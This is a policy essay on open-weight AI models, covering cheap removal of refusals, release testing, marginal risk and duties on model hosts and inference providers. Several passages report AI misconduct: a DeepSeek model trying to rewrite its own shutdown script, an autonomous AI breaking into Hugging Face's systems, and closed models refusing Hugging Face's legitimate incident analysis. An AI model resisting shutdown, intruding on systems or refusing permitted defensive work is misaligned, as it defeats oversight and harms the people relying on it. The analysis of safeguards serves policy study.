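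AISI made a similar recommendation in 2025 in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which describes worst-case testing as a crucial step before an open-weight release. Testers fine-tune the model to be harmful and then measure what it can do. This is more informative than counting the remaining refusals, because the danger depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. AISI also lists staged release and keeping the weights of high-risk systems private as ways to reduce risk.

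*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer. If testers have shown that a system's safeguards can be removed, or nobody has yet shown that they survive adversarial fine-tuning, the system would either get the narrowest access in its tier or be placed provisionally in the next higher tier until the evidence arrives. An untested model would therefore be treated like one that failed, which gives the developer a reason to run the test.

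DeepSeek, a large Chinese developer of open-weight models, has adopted part of this approach. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that separates the decision to release a model's weights from the decision to launch the model on its own service. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will compare each model with its rivals in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open-weight model in an area can be released under normal procedures. One that matches or beats it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the level of the best closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence that the risk is safely below its red lines.

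DeepSeek will also test candidates without the filters that run on its servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites an outside evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. But DeepSeek's test covers the model as the company would publish it, with the refusal training still in the weights, while Hadley wants developers to test the model after someone has edited it.

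### A ban, a test or a delay

Hadley considers open models among the most valuable developments in AI, because they offer privacy and control and let countries without a leading laboratory run capable systems under their own laws. He says he is not arguing against them, but wants them engineered so that nobody can remove a model's refusals without also destroying the abilities that make it useful.

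Hadley's proposal may be more restrictive in practice than this suggests. He thinks the safeguards on all open-weight models can probably be removed. If he is right, almost every developer that ran the test honestly would report that removal had worked, and the decision would depend only on capability. The policy would then effectively ban publishing the weights of the most capable models until someone invents a safeguard that lasts. Hadley doesn't say how capable a model must be to be restricted, and most of the practical effect depends on that threshold.

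In *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He leaves open whether open-weight models are riskier and would use the tests to find out. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from restrictions on open competitors, but Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models. He also argues that stopping American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model.

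A delay is easier to justify than a ban, but it helps only against people who can't get something equivalent elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works this out with a simple model. Suppose a group that is denied a model has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute, at a rate of λ per year. Its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it is still without one after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to the group, publishing it now raises the group's expected capability at time t by

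q × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries. It is 0.70 for the many scattered people who defend computer systems. After one year, publication has added 39% of q for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders, so withholding the model deprives the defenders of more. For opportunistic misusers, who have almost no other way to get such a model, λ is close to zero and publication adds nearly all of q.

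The rates are assumptions rather than measurements. In the calculation, withholding weights is most effective against opportunistic misusers, who presumably include the self-radicalised individuals Hadley worries about most. Commey assumes that default safeguards deter some of these people, even though sophisticated users can remove the safeguards. Ready-made edited copies weaken that assumption, because someone who would never edit a model can still download an edited copy. When Commey varied the inputs, each of the four policies in the model, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, came out best for some inputs.

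Developers could also give selected defenders a model before everyone else. This gives defenders a head start only if they put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If adversaries find substitutes at Commey's rate and defenders take six months on average, six months of early access succeeds about 52% of the time. Doubling it to a year raises that only to about 64%, because adversaries are finding substitutes in the meantime.

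A head start of a few months helps more against some threats than others. Defenders can fix many software flaws in that time. But Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. If so, a few months' head start would achieve little, and the case for withholding such a model would be much stronger.

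### Weaker models

Most people who favour restrictions would exempt weaker models. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supports exempting the less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, from mandatory testing. Hadley's condition also applies only to highly capable models.

Some of his evidence doesn't fit neatly with that condition. He argues that small amounts of help can add up, and that a model can push a lonely person towards violence just by taking the plan seriously. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the American counterterrorism centre that ran the House demonstration, described to NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, edited models that cheerfully praise the idea of building a bomb. A model doesn't need frontier capability to encourage someone, so a threshold based on cyber or biological skills would miss this risk.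 A rule strict enough to catch it would cover a huge number of ordinary models, many of which people have already downloaded. The case for withholding weights is strongest for rare, highly technical dangers and much weaker for encouragement to violence.

### When another developer publishes anyway

A developer's restraint matters less if someone else publishes an equally capable model. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on practical biology questions. But open-weight models already public from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss would have kept little of that capability out of reach.

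The same reasoning applies to countries. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to build safer ones rather than leave the field to China. If every American developer stopped publishing weights, people could still download Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and other Chinese models. Export controls can't recall those copies either. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they work only at certain chokepoints. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because doing so is in its interest too.

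One developer's restraint matters more when its model would be the most capable one available to download. DeepSeek's tiers reflect this because they depend on what others have already published. For example, a DeepSeek model slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight rival needs special approval, but if Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek can release its model under normal procedures. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit what each release adds, but it also means that another developer's careless release can loosen the rule for DeepSeek.

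Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether DeepSeek follows its policy. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the committee that approves these releases draws its members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and brings in outside experts only when necessary. Liu doubts that such voluntary commitments will always hold when they conflict with a company's commercial interests. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety analyses for the most capable models, where that conflict is likely to be strongest.

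## The case for open release despite cheap edits

On 24 July 2026, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, published an open letter in favour of open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But they wrote that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". Their reasons were that defenders need capable models, that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine, and that a few companies would otherwise control the technology.

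The letter came out four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out. Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Hugging Face hosts them. But Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign. In its response, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter is three pages long and contains no data, so most of the evidence on these points comes from elsewhere.

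### Willingness and capability

Removing refusals changes what a model agrees to do but teaches it nothing. If a model can't plan a working cyberattack, an edited copy can't either. Suppose a model's help is worth q to a misuser when it complies, and it refuses a share r of that person's requests. Each request is then worth (1 − r)q on average. An edit that removes every refusal and does no other damage raises this to q, so the gain from the edit is

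q − (1 − r)q = rq

Concerns about GLM-5.2 apply to the version that Z.ai published, before anyone edits it. In the SaferAI tests that The Next Web reported, r was zero for GLM-5.2, so removing its refusals would have added nothing on those tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards do.

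The same formula is much less reassuring for a highly capable model that refuses nearly every harmful request, because r is then close to 1 and the edit makes almost all of q available. A developer that relies on refusals to make a dangerous model safe to publish therefore can't use this argument. The argument shows that refusals should count for little in the release decision and capability for a lot, and Hadley roughly agrees. Merging can also raise q itself by combining skills from several models, though Hitit and colleagues found only small gains. The two sides disagree mainly about how large q is for current models and what to compare it with.

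### Marginal risk

A person who can't get one model may be able to use another, or a search engine. Many supporters of open release therefore want governments to look at marginal risk, the extra risk that publishing a model creates. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, took this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden ordered in October 2023.

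NTIA counts a risk from publishing a model's weights as marginal only if it is greater than each of the following: the risk if the model stayed closed, the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and the risk from models that people can already download.

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with a search engine, 5% with the best model already available to download, and 6% with a new open-weight model. The marginal risk of publishing the new model is one percentage point, although someone who looked at that model alone might attribute the full 6% to it.

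In 2024 the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It already knew about cheap edits, since it listed merging among the ways to change a model without new data and noted that people with the weights can remove safety features. But on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrote that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" compared with information on the internet. It advised the government to keep monitoring open models, and in particular to measure how long they take to match closed ones.

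That finding about uplift is out of date. By 2025, several developers could no longer rule out such help. In Hadley's pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about such weapons or explosives that went beyond what his testers could find in public sources. Search engines have also become a less suitable comparison, because current models can carry out whole tasks rather than just find documents. In Epoch AI's tests, for example, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

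Open-weight models are still months behind closed models, so they do not raise the best capability available. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) overstated how close open-weight models were when it argued in June that they had closed the gap, and that it was therefore too late to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people. Mythos is a closed model that Anthropic had restricted because of those abilities.

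The comparison with a closed model depends on both capability and how much help a misuser can get before the provider steps in. Someone who opens an account has to get past refusals, filters and monitoring, and may lose the account. An edited open-weight model, though less capable, adds a lot to what that person can do if these safeguards work well, but little if they work badly. Hadley considers closed models' defences against terrorist misuse shallow and uneven, which on this comparison helps the case for open release.

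The third comparison, with open-weight models that are already public, favours release most, because most new open-weight models are no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. It doesn't support releasing a model that is better than any already public, and Z.ai seems to accept that such releases need extra care. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work.

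Small additions can also accumulate. In the invented example, ten successive releases that each add one percentage point would raise the attacker's chance from 5% to 15%, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. NTIA partly anticipated this when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another. It also noted that evidence of a dangerous capability might appear only after someone had built or released a model with it. In 2024 a government could treat that as a reason to monitor and wait. Open-weight models now follow closed ones within months, so a government has only that long after a danger is discovered in a closed model to decide what to do about the next open one.

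### Terrorists and new technology

Uplift matters only if dangerous people use it. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient without transforming them. They judge a technology by its capability, its availability and the effect terrorists get from using it.

AI tools are widely available and easy to use, and they make propaganda faster to produce and targets quicker to research, but terrorists could already do both from a laptop. Glazzard and colleagues are more doubtful that AI will give terrorists new weapons, because terrorists rarely work at the frontier of knowledge. They tend to find new uses for ordinary objects, as the Provisional IRA did in the 1970s when it built bombs with a Swiss timer made to remind drivers when their parking would expire. Al-Qaeda invested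 heavily in chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never shown a serious ability to use them. Making and deploying such weapons takes practical skill as well as information.

The effect of AI propaganda is also uncertain. More propaganda competes for the same limited attention, and followers who value religious authority may distrust text written by a machine. Glazzard and colleagues add that exaggerating the threat also does harm. It diverts money and attention from other counterterrorism work to hypothetical AI attacks, and fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

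Hadley accepts nearly all of this reasoning but replies that an edited model on a private computer meets the sceptics' criteria for a tool that terrorists would adopt. Glazzard and colleagues, who are among the sceptics, suggest that terrorists may have been slow to take up AI partly because someone could be watching the services they use, and a private model removes that drawback. Such a model need not be far behind the frontier, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

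But the criteria help predict which tools terrorists will adopt, and are little help in predicting how much harm they will do with them. Glazzard and colleagues already agree that AI is cheap and easy to get, but they doubt that it makes attacks more frequent or more deadly. Hadley's reply doesn't settle that, because his record of plots and attacks involving AI can't show what the attackers would have done without it.

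The two sides also partly have different people in mind. Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from organised groups, while Hadley is most concerned about individuals who radicalise themselves, since a little help and a lot of encouragement might make more difference to them. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits either view. On present evidence, terrorism seems a fairly weak reason to withhold ordinary open-weight models. The case for withholding a model would be stronger if it substantially helped someone make a biological weapon, because a single successful attack could kill so many people.

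### Defenders who need models that don't refuse

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into some of Hugging Face's internal computers and stole credentials. The company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first sent the material to leading closed models through paid services, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a victim examining them from an attacker using them. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

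Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days it would normally have expected. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident.

This is good evidence that some defenders need a model they can run privately that will handle dangerous material. It is less direct evidence that they need to edit models, since Hugging Face did not report changing GLM-5.2, which already refused unusually few requests. A defender whose only open-weight model had strict refusals would have more reason to remove them. Hugging Face also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

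Closed developers could meet part of this need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model. Willison notes that Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a vulnerability into a working attack, so a company with access to Mythos might have had less trouble. But a company would have to arrange that access in advance and would still have to send the data outside the company. Smaller firms may not qualify for access.

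Attackers can also download GLM-5.2, so one successful investigation can't show that open weights help defenders more than they help attackers. Amodei's doubt about the letter's claim therefore still stands, especially for biology.

### Studying and correcting models

Much of what researchers know about refusals, including the work of Arditi and colleagues and the later corrections to it, comes from studying open-weight models. AISI says that certain kinds of safety research, including some by its own Model Transparency team, require access to the weights. NTIA made a similar point in 2024 about universities, non-profits and individuals, most of whom have no advanced model of their own.

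Editing also lets people correct a model without waiting for its developer. GPT-4o's users depended on OpenAI to undo its flattery, but someone with the same problem in an open-weight model could try to reduce it with a steering vector. They would need to test the edited copy, because the edit might make something else worse.

The letter's signatories compare open models to open-source software, where many people can inspect the code and fix its faults. The comparison works well for faults that harm the user, such as flattery or factual errors, because the user wants the fix and will install it. It works badly for safeguards that protect other people from the user, because someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals has no reason to download a version with stronger ones. Research on open weights can also expose new ways to attack closed models, as NTIA noted, because the two share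 some properties.

Still, closed developers also benefit from this research, because they can apply what outsiders learn to every deployed copy of their models. Open models may therefore improve safeguards mainly on closed ones. This is a real benefit, but a slightly odd argument for relying on open models to be safe.

### Concentrated control

The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". Outsiders can't inspect those models properly, and a fault or break-in at one company could affect everyone who depends on it. The Hugging Face incident gives this some support, because keeping weights private did not stop OpenAI's models from causing harm outside the company. Fortune reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models drove the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released.

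Closed developers also decide what their customers' AI will refuse. Hugging Face had a legitimate task in a serious emergency, and another company's rules prevented it from using the best tools. A business with its own copy of an open-weight model can change what the model refuses, or choose a host that has done so. Amodei accepts that open weights give customers more control and increase competition in at least some uses.

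Publishing weights spreads this power only partly. Few organisations can train a frontier model, and most customers for the largest models will still depend on an inference provider, although they can switch to another that offers the same model. Editors also depend on developers to keep releasing new models. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing, people could keep editing Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, but those models would gradually become outdated.

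Governments can also cut off a closed model. The American government banned Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, and Willison suspects it did so because it misunderstood how Fable differed from Mythos. Versions of Fable are on sale again, but a company that had built its products on the model could do little during the ban. A company running GLM-5.2 on its own computers would not have faced that interruption, though a government with good reason to stop people using GLM-5.2 would have no comparable way to do it.

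## The case for duties on those who edit, host and serve models

Governments that leave developers free to publish weights can still regulate what happens afterwards. Most users of edited models either download a file that someone else changed and uploaded to a host, or pay an inference provider to run one. A third group of proposals would therefore put legal duties on these intermediaries. Editors would have to label and test what they publish, hosts would have to restrict or remove dangerous files, and inference providers would have to check their customers.

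Julie Inman Grant, head of Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares model hosts to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, also urge hosts to act without waiting for complaints. Duties on intermediaries would make unrestricted copies harder to get while leaving the original models available to hospitals, researchers and security teams. This would work only if users depend on fairly few intermediaries and the edited copies are noticeably more dangerous than the originals.

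### How many edited models there are

Recent counts of models without refusals range from about 6,000 to more than 15,000, mainly because they cover different sets of models. NPR's count, carried by Michigan Public, was over 6,000 in May 2026 and covered models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 in July, using a slightly wider set of labels.

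In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) had already found 8,608 models by September 2025, because he searched Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". That search also picks up fine-tuned and role-play models, some of which may still refuse harmful requests. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 by tracing which models and datasets each model came from. They counted any model without safeguards, including base models that never had refusal training to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million downloads. An online catalogue of more than 15,000 models includes fine-tuned models and every repackaged copy, so it can count a single edit many times.

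The tenfold rise since 2024 that NPR reported is the best guide to growth, because both figures seem to count the same label. None of these numbers measures how many people use edited models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across his whole collection, which was less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face. One ordinary Qwen model had nearly as many, at 38.4 million. Download counts also overstate the number of users, because a rented computer that starts afresh may download the same model again.

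### How the edited copies behave

Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. He counted partial answers as compliance and used GPT-5 as the grader, after checking that it agreed with his own judgement of compliance on 99.7% of 300 sample answers.

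Editing alone does not explain the gap of about 61 percentage points. Most of the 20 edited models were not made from any of the five originals, and some had gone through fine-tuning or merging as well as refusal removal. The list of unsafe prompts also includes requests that Chinese regulations forbid but most people elsewhere would not consider dangerous, such as a poem in praise of Tibetan independence. Compliance with plainly harmful instructions, such as writing a script for a phishing attack, is more informative. It rose from almost nothing to over 75%.

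Most of the tested models were modest, however. Sokhansanj chose models that run on high-end consumer hardware, and the most common size in the collection was 8.1 billion parameters. Few of the tested models could have helped an expert attacker much, though they might have been more useful to someone running a phishing scam.

### A few accounts supply most downloads

The 8,608 repositories came from 1,303 accounts, but five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj could track, and the top 20 had 85.8%. (The study's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but that would be about 65 accounts, and their share must be larger than the top 20's.) One account had published 1,593 repositories.

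This concentration appeals to regulators, who could write to 20 account holders far more easily than to 1,303. But most of these publishers seem to be individuals or small teams, and Hugging Face does not require them to identify themselves. They also became dominant when publishing edited models carried little risk. If a host suspended them, other people could upload the same files.

Suppose a rule covers accounts with a share c of downloads, and a share s of the people it blocks find another copy. Total downloads then fall by

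c(1 − s)

With c = 0.858, the fall is about 43% if half of those people find another copy, and under 9% if nine in ten do. Concentration therefore helps a regulator only if other copies are hard to find.

### What hosts forbid and what they enforce

Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Its rules require uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy from August 2026. The company can remove files and suspend accounts. It also promises immediate action against content that is designed to break into systems or attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

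How these rules apply to a general-purpose model without refusals is debatable. Removing refusals seems to do the opposite of minimising the risk of pro-terror material. The clause on hacking depends more on what the content is designed to do, and someone can upload an edited coding model without mentioning cyberattacks. Lin and colleagues treat uncensored models as violations of the policy, but they found that Hugging Face did not screen for them and intervened only after users reported them. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

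Enforcement still looked patchy in November 2026, when Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but that many others remained. Stan (2026) describes a similar problem with image models in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation.

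Australia has gone further than most countries in regulating hosts. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) covers model distribution platforms based anywhere, to the extent that they serve people in Australia. Penalties for failing to comply can reach A$49.5 million. After eSafety raised concerns under the standard, Hugging Face changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risks of the models they upload. This shows that a national regulator can change a global host's rules. But the new terms cover only child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, so they do little about ordinary cybercrime, and Hugging Face must enforce them only when it learns of a breach.

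The definition of a host also matters. Australia's covers services that let users upload models and have making models available as one of their purposes. In a letter in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub, a site for sharing software, argued that it doesn't qualify, partly because it blocks files over 100 mebibytes. The most common file size in Sokhansanj's collection was 15.8 gigabytes, about 150 times that limit. This supports GitHub's argument about models, but GitHub also hosts software that automates refusal removal, which a rule about model files wouldn't cover.

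On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the site will stay open to every model builder, and mentions safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve. Nvidia could certainly afford better moderation, but it also sells the chips that run open models, so strict limits on what people can download might cost it business.

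### Companies that sell access to edited models

In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many inference providers. This suggested that hardly anyone was selling access to edited models through the main commercial channels, so people had to download them.

That changed within a year. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that on 31 August 2026 Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up, launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 only that month. On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the start-up offers the model to security testers, trust-and-safety teams, defence contractors and others, and invites visitors to try it free. Customers don't need a powerful computer or any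 knowledge of model editing.

The service won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Customers can also write their own rules for when the service allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates a request. This suits a bank whose security team wants to test its own systems but doesn't want staff misusing the model. These rules don't restrain a customer who intends harm, because customers write the rules themselves.

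Inference providers handle every request, so they look like a good place to put a duty to monitor misuse. Such a duty would conflict with one of the selling points of Abliteration, which advertises that it keeps no customer data by default. Both criminals and legitimate customers with confidential material will want that privacy.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies are selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. 商傳媒 notes that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards, and that the voluntary checks the Trump administration introduced in August don't apply to open-source models.

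Other providers have entered the market. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertises edited versions of GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model from several providers, and switches between them automatically. Customers of such a service don't have to depend on any one provider, so a duty on one company would have little effect unless its competitors had it too.

Many people use edited models through ordinary apps and may not know which model the app runs. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, for purposes including erotic role-play and writing malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Such businesses are easier to find than an anonymous uploader because they have websites and payment accounts.

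### Labels, gates, takedowns and customer checks

Labels are the mildest measure. A host could require each edited model's page to name the original, describe the change and give any test results. Hugging Face already has a tag that shows visitors a warning before they see a repository, although users can switch the warning off. Labels would help a business avoid installing an edited model by accident.

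These labels are a poor basis for restrictions, however. Uploaders write "uncensored" on their models because it attracts users. If the word led to removal, many of them would stop using it, and the counts that rely on such words would become useless too. Lin and colleagues found that descriptions were often incomplete even without that incentive, which is why they inferred a model's nature from its relatives. A host could do the same, but an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can also omit its relatives, and the host would then need technical ways to trace it.

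Developers often gate their original models, which means people must log in, and sometimes accept conditions, before downloading them. Sokhansanj points out that third parties who upload copies don't necessarily keep the gate, so users can download those copies without being tracked. A host could close this gap by applying the original's gate to every copy it knows about. Determined people could still open accounts under false names, but the host would have some record to give investigators after a serious crime.

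Takedowns are stronger but easy to undo. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. People can also pass files directly to one another, with no host to receive a takedown order. Payment processors pressed the image-model site Civitai to ban models of real people. Its users then organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had given notice before removing the files, so users had time to copy them. The episode also shows that payment companies can change a host's policy quickly.

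Edited models are also easy to remake after a host removes them. Anyone with the original model and suitable hardware can repeat the edit, often within minutes, whereas restoring a pirated film requires another copy of it. The developer of a popular tool for making such edits told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available even if hosts remove edited models. He thinks a few big companies already have too much power over what AI may say, and a duty on the dominant host would give that host some of the same power.

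Takedowns may still have some effect on people who wouldn't go to that trouble. Commey's calculation suggested that withholding a model hinders opportunistic misusers most, and the same is probably true of removing ready-made copies. Someone acting on impulse may give up if the first search finds nothing, but a criminal group won't.

Customer checks can do more than takedowns when the customer needs the provider's computers. Abliteration and its competitors could verify who is buying, ask for evidence that a security tester has permission to attack a system, and cut off accounts that show signs of real attacks. eSafety's action against a British company behind three popular "nudify" services suggests that duties on services can work. The services had about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, and the company withdrew them from Australia after an official warning. But a provider that blocks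 one country still serves the others, and some users can disguise where they are.

Checks also burden people with good reasons to use an edited model. Michigan Public's report mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. While investigating a break-in, Hugging Face itself needed a model that wouldn't refuse, and had no time to fill in forms. Providers could approve such users in advance, but a small company might not think to apply until it was under attack. GitHub handles a similar problem by forbidding direct support for active attacks while allowing material with both harmful and legitimate uses. That distinction is harder to apply to a model, because the same file can be used for attacks and for legitimate work.

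None of these measures affects someone who already has a model on a private machine. How much this matters depends largely on the model's size. An 8-billion-parameter model runs on a good home computer, so no one can intervene after the download. With a model as large as Kimi K3, most users will need a provider for as long as they use it. Duties on inference providers are therefore best suited to the largest models, which are also the most capable. But these duties cover a given level of capability only temporarily, because smaller models soon catch up with earlier frontier ones.

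### Export controls and the remaining chokepoints

Export controls can also put duties on intermediaries, but as Khawam argues, they have to apply at the right chokepoints. Such controls can be both powerful and blunt. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

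The order could take effect because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. With open-weight models, the obvious options for a government are to act before the developer publishes or to regulate companies that run the published model for others. The June order treated the use of a hosted model as an export. If that interpretation is right, a similar order might cover an American company that runs GLM-5.3 for foreign customers, even though the file is already abroad. It wouldn't cover a Chinese provider serving the same customers.

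The Anthropic case also illustrates a risk of relying on customer checks. A rule that treats customers differently works only if the provider can tell them apart, and otherwise it may shut everyone out. Banks already have procedures for identifying their customers, but an inference provider that gives free trials to anyone with an email address would have to create them first.

Duties on edited copies also achieve little when the original has weak safeguards, because attackers can use the original instead. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the unedited GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also found weak safeguards on the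 earlier GLM-5.2.

A rule for inference providers would be more useful if it depended on what their services let customers do, whichever version of a model they run. Australia's standard already does this for some kinds of content. A service that can generate sexually explicit or banned material counts as "high impact" unless its controls make that risk immaterial, and the definition applies whether the model is edited or original.

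## Whether tests of the original model hold for an edited copy

A rule based on what customers can do with a service depends on test results, and most published results describe the developer's original file. A provider that runs an edited copy could repeat every test, but testing is slow and expensive, while many edits take minutes. Relying on the developer's results would be much easier. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the developer claimed the results showed.

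### Three claims a test can support

The narrowest claim drawn from a test is about the exact file, for example that one checkpoint, run with particular settings, refused 98 of 100 harmful requests. A broader claim is that the same file will behave similarly in ordinary use, where customers' requests and software differ from the tester's. The broadest claim covers every model that someone could cheaply make from the file. A decision to publish the weights needs the broadest claim, because people who download them can make any of those models.

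Suppose the original model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and three cheaply edited copies comply with 5%, 30% and 90%. The 2% result applies only to the original file. Across all the copies someone could cheaply make, the worst case is at least 90%, but a tester who made only the 5% and 30% copies would have reported 30%. Testing edited copies can therefore show that a safety claim about all such copies is false, but can't prove it true, because an edit that nobody tried might do worse.

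Interpolation, merging and permanent refusal removal each create a new weights file, so a claim about the original file doesn't cover the result. Run-time steering leaves the file unchanged, so the claim about the file remains true and checking the file reveals no problem. But the operator's software changes how the model behaves, so the claim about ordinary use fails. Of these edits, refusal removal most undermines the broadest claim if the developer based that claim on refusals. Merging also threatens it, because the result depends partly on the other models in the merge, some of which may not exist yet when the developer runs its tests.

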